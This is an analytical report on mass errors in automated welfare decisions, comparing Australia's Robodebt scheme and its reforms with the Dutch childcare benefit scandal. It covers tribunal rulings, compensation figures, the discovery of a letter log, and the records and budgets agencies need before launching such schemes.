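For years the government's computers had misapplied the law on how to count earnings when a pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights. The errors were often small in a single fortnight but added up, and they produced at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. In 2024 a senior tribunal panel ruled on how the department should have calculated the earnings. Carney writes that the department suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly. But in 2025 a majority of the Federal Court reached a different answer, which the High Court upheld in 2026. Under that answer, if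 an official knows when pay arrived but can't establish when the person earned it, the official must count it in the fortnight it arrived. Parliament passed a retrospective law to deal with the past cases.

The department stopped collection before recalculating. If it had recalculated every case as soon as the tribunal ruled, it would have had to do the work again. After any adverse ruling, an agency can likewise pause the harmful action at once and wait for a final decision before it recalculates. Pausing delays repayment and may make a few debts harder to collect, but these losses are small compared with the harm of collecting hundreds of thousands of debts that do not exist.

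Agencies also object to the cost of changing a rule. When British judges found that Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, was treating people with irregular pay dates wrongly, the government successfully argued that a general rebuild would be too expensive. This argument gets stronger the longer an agency waits, because more cases and software come to depend on the rule. An agency can reduce this cost by building software that lets staff change the rules without changing the rest of the system.

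### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and rules and algorithms that independent experts could inspect. It also suggested a body with power to monitor and audit such systems. The commission recommended that the departments identify important tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials, including the head of the Department of Social Services.

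The government acted on tribunals first. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and its law addresses most of the ways in which officials had kept the Robodebt rulings quiet:

- The president must publish any decision that the president considers to contain a significant legal conclusion or have significant policy implications.
- The tribunal can compel a department to attend a hearing.
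- The president can send an important case to a Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three members, at least one of them the president or a deputy. Other members, except judges, must take its guidance into account.
- The president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems. A revived watchdog, the Administrative Review Council, can investigate them, and departments have three months to report what they have done.

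Much of this depends on how the tribunal uses its discretion. It finished 4,358 social security cases between October 2024 and the end of June 2025, and by the end of July it had published 104 social security decisions. Second hearings in social security cases used to be public but are now private. In December 2024, the president referred the dispute over pay periods to the council, the first systemic problem he had referred to it. The council decided in March 2025 not to investigate. Kyrou acknowledged that the department could have avoided a panel ruling on Robodebt by settling the case.

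A 2025 law requires agency heads and their staff to help with the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigations and gives the ombudsman wider access to records. It responded to the commission's finding that the ombudsman had failed to use its existing powers and had left its doubts about Robodebt's legality out of its reports.

The government has not yet developed the automation framework. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in November 2024, and in July 2026 the government committed to developing it. From 10 December 2026, privacy law requires agencies to disclose in their privacy policies when a program uses personal data to make decisions that could significantly affect people. Carney thinks agencies will not have to explain how the program works. The government also refused to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. Lawyers in the Federal Court cases had struggled to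 find out exactly how Robodebt worked.

### What happened to the officials

In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees conduct in the civil service, found that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services, committed 12 of the breaches, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Her breaches included failing to make sure that anyone sought legal advice.

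The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which began investigating 21 months later, in April 2025. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues in the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister (Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*).

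Neither official will face prosecution as a result of the NACC's investigation. The NACC concluded that it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because courts cannot use key admissions that people made to its investigators. It did not examine the handling of the tribunal's rulings. A legal duty to appeal or apply a ruling within 60 days would make that handling easier to judge, because an outsider would only have to check the dates.

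### Would the new system stop another Robodebt?

Kyrou thinks the new tribunal would probably have sent the next similar case to the senior panel by March 2017, after Carney's first decision. The department would then have had to attend, and the ruling would have been public.

Carney accepts that the reforms restore individuals' rights to challenge a decision and largely prevent the government from hiding rulings. But he calls the new arrangements for systemic problems "a necessary, but quite insufficient, remedy", because so few people reach the tribunal. By his calculation, only one Robodebt in 2,000 reached it. The courts ended Robodebt because it was unlawful, and he doubts that anyone could have stopped a scheme that was lawful but just as inaccurate. He wants complete openness about algorithms in welfare and an independent regulator that can enforce standards. He also rejects lighter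 rules for "low-risk" systems, because a small error can become a large one when it is repeated every fortnight, as in the dispute over pay periods.

Both men have a stake in the answer, Kyrou as the tribunal's president and Carney as the member whom the department ignored. Carney's figure of one in 2,000 is a very low take-up rate, but at 20,000 debts a week it would still have produced ten cases a week. That would have been enough to expose the rule, since the proposed trigger needs only five.

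His concern about speed is harder to answer. Appellants must still go through internal review before they can reach the tribunal, and the department allows itself 49 days to complete that review. At 20,000 debts a week, it could raise 140,000 debts in that time.

The compliance system for unemployed people supports Carney's doubts, because the tribunal neither detected nor referred the system's unlawful cancellations. The department knew of the problem by about September 2023, two months after the Royal Commission reported, but took another ten months to stop the cancellations. Carney notes that the ombudsman's two reports in 2025 found many of the same causes as in Robodebt. In December 2025 the department promised that officials would always take part in decisions to impose penalties.

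People whose payments stop may also have little reason to suspect a legal error. A jobseeker who had missed an appointment could easily assume that the cancellation was lawful, whereas many Robodebt recipients knew that they had declared their income correctly. Appeals are therefore likely to expose factual errors sooner than misapplied law, so an agency needs lawyers to check its software against the statute whenever either one changes.

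An agency can also limit the damage by starting slowly. If a new scheme could raise only 500 debts a week until the tribunal had decided its first 20 appeals, 3,500 people instead of 140,000 would receive doubtful debts during a 49-day internal review. But if people appealed only one debt in 2,000, those 20 appeals would take about 80 weeks to arrive. To get them sooner, the agency would have to pay for legal help to bring some of the first cases, or itself refer them to the tribunal.

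## Repairing mass errors after the event

An agency that learns it has wronged thousands of people can stop the harm within days, but undoing it takes much longer. The work has six parts:

1. Stop collecting, so that the harm doesn't grow while officials measure it.
2. List everybody the faulty rule or data affected, including people who never complained.
3. Reverse the decisions, either in bulk or after examining each case.
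4. Repay the money.
5. Compensate people for what followed, such as an eviction or a lost job.
6. Correct the records that other bodies received.

Australia reversed Robodebt in bulk. The Netherlands examined its childcare benefit cases one by one, and it is still paying for the consequences.

### Refunding Robodebt

In May 2020, six months after the Federal Court declared a debt calculated by averaging income baseless, the Australian government promised to cancel 470,000 debts based wholly or partly on averaging and to refund what people had paid. Refunds began in July, and most people had their money by the end of the year. Nobody had to show what they had earned. The first list of debts was incomplete, and in 2022 a new government dropped reviews of nearly 200,000 more people.

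According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment on the class action, the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of just under $2,000 each. Some of those people did owe something. Someone who had paid an averaged debt of $2,000 but owed only $500 got the whole $2,000 back, because working out the $500 would have required fortnightly wage records that the scheme had never collected.

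The refund did not compensate people who had borrowed money or fallen ill over a false debt. The first class action settlement added $112 million, which was less than $300 per person and little more than interest. After the Royal Commission published evidence of what officials had known, the claimants went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The refunds and the two settlements together average about $3,100 for each of the 433,000 people.

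### How Dutch parents became fraud suspects

The Dutch childcare benefit covers most of the cost of a nursery or childminder. The tax administration's benefits office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, pays it in advance and settles the account after the year ends. After news of organised benefit fraud caused an outcry in parliament in 2013, the tax administration set up a team to find childminding agencies and other intermediaries that helped people cheat. When the team suspected an agency, officials could stop the benefit of the parents who used it. In 2014 they did this to more than 200 families linked to one agency in Eindhoven, many of whom had a migrant background.

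Parents who could not document everything faced enormous debts. Suppose a year's childcare cost €15,000, the benefit covered 90 per cent, and a mother could prove that she had paid only €1,000 of her own €1,500 share. Under a proportional rule, she would be entitled to 90 per cent of the €14,500 she could account for, and would have to repay €450. The benefits office held that a parent in this position had no right to any benefit that year, so it would have reclaimed all €13,500. A missing signature on a contract could have the same effect.

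Officials also recorded some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence. According to the Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026), that label could prevent a parent from getting a personal repayment plan or settling their debts out of court. A family with very little money might then have to repay several years of benefit at once.

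Parents who appealed could not see the evidence against them because the office withheld documents, and officials blacked out page after page of the files it released in 2019. For years the Raad van State (Council of State), the country's highest administrative court, ruled that the law required the office to reclaim the full amount. On 23 October 2019 it changed its interpretation and held that the office could reclaim less and had to consider whether the result was proportionate. In 2021 it acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

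In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the benefits office, advised that the office had treated the Eindhoven parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the repair.

### What the algorithm did

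The benefits office used a risk model to score applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked the files did not learn why the model had given a high score. SyRI, the fraud-detection tool that a Dutch court struck down, was a separate system.

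| Part of the system | What it contributed | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Selected families for checks, partly by nationality | Officials would have checked other families and reclaimed just as much |
| Mass letters | Asked for documents, after which silence could end the benefit | Fewer parents would have lost their benefit without anyone speaking to them |
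| Officials | Treated groups as suspects and withheld files | Many parents could have cleared themselves |
| The law | Paid in advance and had no clear rule for partial faults | Small faults would have led to small debts |
| Judges | Upheld full repayment until 2019 | Parents might have won years earlier |
| Ministers and parliament | Demanded strict action against fraud | Officials would have had less reason to be harsh |

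The criteria for recognising victims suggest that the model was not the main cause of the harm. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from Palmen dated 3 July 2026, lists the five signs of bias that assessors looked for. These were stopping the benefit without examining the individual case, asking for too many documents, running a zero-tolerance investigation, failing to ask for missing information, and cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Officials could have done all of this without a model, using a paper list. Removing nationality from the model would have distributed the harm more fairly, but a family picked at random could still have lost a year's benefit over €500.

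### Five years of individual assessment

The Dutch government had no list of victims, so parents had to come forward. It promised €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, whatever they had lost, and a new recovery body assessed each case with the parent. The body finished assessing the more than 69,000 applications at the end of 2025, according to a letter published by the Dutch parliament. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains Palmen's answers to questions from the lower house, gives the fullest figures.

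| Measure | Figure at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Parents recognised | 43,753 |
| Children recognised | 122,715 |
| Payment after full assessment | €30,000 for about 60 per cent of parents, and €40,400 on average |
| Spending so far | About €6.9 billion |
| Expected total | No more than €11.6 billion |

Spending comes to about €158,000 for each recognised parent, or about €41,000 for each recognised parent or child. Basic compensation made up only €1.7 billion of it. Children received an average of about €7,000 each. The state also cancelled €1.06 billion of debts to public bodies and paid off private debts, averaging about €13,900, for 15,502 parents. Without that help, creditors could have taken much of the compensation.

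The first stage was a quick check, which failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, a third of the total. The error did less damage than it could have because every applicant could still get a full assessment. Parents who passed the quick check could receive €30,000 early. An agency under time pressure can likewise use a quick check to approve payments and leave refusals to a full assessment.

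The full assessment needed many people. The recovery body had 420 full-time staff at the start of 2021, 2,320 at the start of 2025 and 1,562 a year later. That adds up to roughly 8,000 years of work, or about six weeks for each application, though staff also handled objections and payments to children. If a year of work costs €100,000, the staff cost about €800 million. Paying €30,000 to each of the 25,000 or so unrecognised applicants without any assessment would have cost about €750 million, but such an offer would have attracted many more applicants.

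Parents rated the assessment 7.1 out of 10 on average, but 41 per cent gave the objection procedure a failing mark. At the end of 2025 the recovery body had 8,703 objections open. By then, courts had ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed the date 14,083 times.

### The log that officials thought did not exist

Many parents had lost their benefit because the office had no record that they had answered its letters. When officials designed the repair in 2020, they believed the office had kept no complete record of letters and replies. That was true of files staff had handled manually, and the officials assumed it was also true of the mass mailings. If a parent did not remember a letter and nobody could find a copy, the assessor accepted the parent's account.

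In the summer of 2024 the recovery body learned of a log of requests, reminders and replies that the benefits office was still using in its daily work. Palmen described the discovery in a letter of 17 March 2026, also published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She conceded that the log might have affected assessors' conversations with parents if the assessors had had access to it earlier.

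In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the state had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If NRC is right, almost half of the recognised parents did not qualify, and those parents received at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

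Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. A record that a letter went out does not show that it arrived. Replies could also be missing from the log, for example if parents did not use the standard form or handed in papers at a counter. Once assessors had recognised a parent on this ground, they stopped looking for other signs of bias, so some of the 20,000 may have qualified anyway. In her March letter Palmen described the log as including replies, but in her July letter she wrote that it showed only that the standard letter had gone out.

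These objections make NRC's figure uncertain, but they don't show that it is too high by any particular amount. The government won't reassess anyone to find out, and it will reclaim money only from people who knowingly gave false information or knew that they had no right to it. That is reasonable, since a second round of repayment demands would frighten families the state has already wronged. But the recovery body now uses the log in objections and appeals, so two parents with the same history may get different results depending on when officials decided their cases.

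### Proving the damage again

Parents who lost more than the basic payment covers can claim for additional damage. An expert committee used to assess each claim, and Palmen estimated in July that clearing the queue that way would take another 10 to 20 years. Since December 2025, parents have been able to get fixed amounts for events such as losing a home. They can tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, or enter their losses themselves on a government website, MijnHerstel. They have to show that the events plausibly happened, sometimes with documents, but do not need strict proof.

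Parents whose losses don't fit the fixed amounts can ask for an individual calculation. They then have to show that reclaiming the benefit caused the loss and how large the loss was. The result can be lower than the fixed offer, which they can no longer accept. An individual calculation is more exact, but parents have to collect evidence, perhaps ten years old, for the state that withheld the original file.

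The fixed amounts have not yet made the process fast. SGH completes about 300 claims a month and needs to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). It had about 7,250 claims in July, which would take two years to complete at its present pace. MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month, yet four in five parents choose SGH. In written questions, the member of parliament Moinat cites a newspaper report that claims wait 180 days before SGH takes them up (*De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). Palmen told parliament in September that the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 was under pressure, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026).

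About 16,000 parents are waiting for a decision on additional damage. On 2 December 2026 the Council of State ruled that it could not set a realistic deadline, because the benefits office could not tell it how long a claim usually takes (Raad van State, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen*, 2026). It therefore keeps to the statutory two weeks, although it knows the office will miss that deadline. The office will pay no penalty for doing so until June 2027. The judges thought that fines would not speed up the work and could slow it down. They accepted that this is hard to reconcile with parents' right to effective legal protection.

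### The children

Statistics Netherlands found that authorities had placed about 2,000 children of victims outside their homes between 2015 and 2022. Its comparison with similar families did not show that the scandal had made such placements more likely. Because that result concerns averages, it cannot rule out that debt led to the removal of a particular child. According to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026), the government had promised to have all the placement files reassessed but was still not doing so in September 2026.

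*Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) reports an interim judgment in which the Hague district court held that the state had acted unlawfully towards one mother's children, because it could have foreseen that years of reclaiming her benefit would harm them. If other courts rule the same way, a payment to the parent will no longer settle the family's claims.

### Bulk reversal or individual assessment

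| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| How the state found people | Its own debt records | Parents applied |
| What they had to show | Nothing, for the refund | Their history, in a conversation with an assessor |
| Time | About seven months for most refunds | More than five years for the assessments |
| Average payment | About A$3,100, including both settlements | €40,400, before additional damage |
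| Main error | Refunds to people who owed part of the debt | Victims missed at first, and perhaps payments to people who were not victims |

Australia had the easier task because its debts all came from one faulty calculation and averaged about $4,100. Dutch officials had wronged parents in several different ways, and some families lost their homes as well as their benefit. Still, the Dutch state could probably have repaid in bulk the parents who had lost a whole year's benefit over an unpaid share of the childcare costs. It could have recalculated their benefit using the proportional rule and sent them the difference.

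Let *q* be the share of people who were truly wronged, *A* the average payment, *c* the cost of examining one case and *D* the harm that waiting does to a wronged person. Paying everyone costs less than examining everyone first when

(1 − q) × A < c + q × D

Suppose 80 per cent of people were wronged. Refunding everyone A$2,000 would waste an average of A$400 per person. That would pay for perhaps a day of an official's time, so examining each case is not worthwhile even if waiting does no harm. Paying everyone €30,000 would waste an average of €6,000 per person, which may be more than a careful check of each case would cost.

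Refunds and compensation for consequences should follow different procedures. A refund cannot overpay anybody by more than the agency took from them, so the agency can make refunds in bulk. Compensation can far exceed the amount taken, and the agency can assess it afterwards, with fixed amounts for common losses. Australia made the refund quickly, but its main payment for consequences came five years later. The Dutch combined both in one large sum and had to decide who was a victim before they could return anything.

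### What to build before launch

All of this depends on records that an agency must start keeping on the first day.

| Record | What it allows later | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| The data used in each decision, with source and date | Recalculating the result | Robodebt had no fortnightly wages |
| The version of the rule | Listing everyone whom a faulty version affected | Dutch parents had to come forward |
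| Letters sent and replies received | Checking whether a person had a chance to answer | Assessors worked for four years without the log |
| Labels, and every body that received them | Removing them everywhere | Dutch parents still sue to find out whether they were labelled |
| Money taken, by date and method | Refunding without an application | People must find old bank statements |

The people repairing an error can't use a log they don't know exists, so the agency should keep a catalogue of its records and test it before launch. To test it, the agency can pick a rule, ask staff to list everyone the rule has affected, and time them. The list also needs current addresses and bank details.

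Labels are particularly hard to trace. In November 2026 the Council of State gave an interim ruling in the case of a woman who believed the benefits office had wrongly marked her as grossly negligent. The office had replied that its systems showed no such label. The judges gave the office ten weeks to investigate and decide again. If it finds no relevant records, it must explain how it searched and in which systems. With a single register of labels and recipients, the office could have answered her at once.

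The agency must also be able to hand over a file quickly. Dutch staff compile and redact parents' files by hand, and some run to more than a thousand pages. The average wait fell from 91 days in 2025 to 45 in 2026. If software stores other people's data separately from the start, it can produce a readable copy without anyone blacking out pages. Privacy law limits how long an agency may keep such records, but the agency can justify keeping them for at least as long as it can reclaim money from the person.

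The last item is a budget. Suppose an agency expects to make 100,000 adverse decisions and 5 per cent of them will be wrongful. If each wrongful decision takes €2,000, causes €500 of other losses and costs €200 to put right, the agency should set aside

5,000 × (€2,000 + €500 + €200) = €13.5 million

or €135 for every adverse decision. Past payouts are a poor guide to the amount needed, because some agencies, like HMRC in its Child Benefit scheme, compensate only people who can show their losses. A finance ministry should subtract the reserve from the scheme's promised savings. If the scheme looks worthwhile only without the reserve, its savings depend on wrongly treated people never getting their money back.
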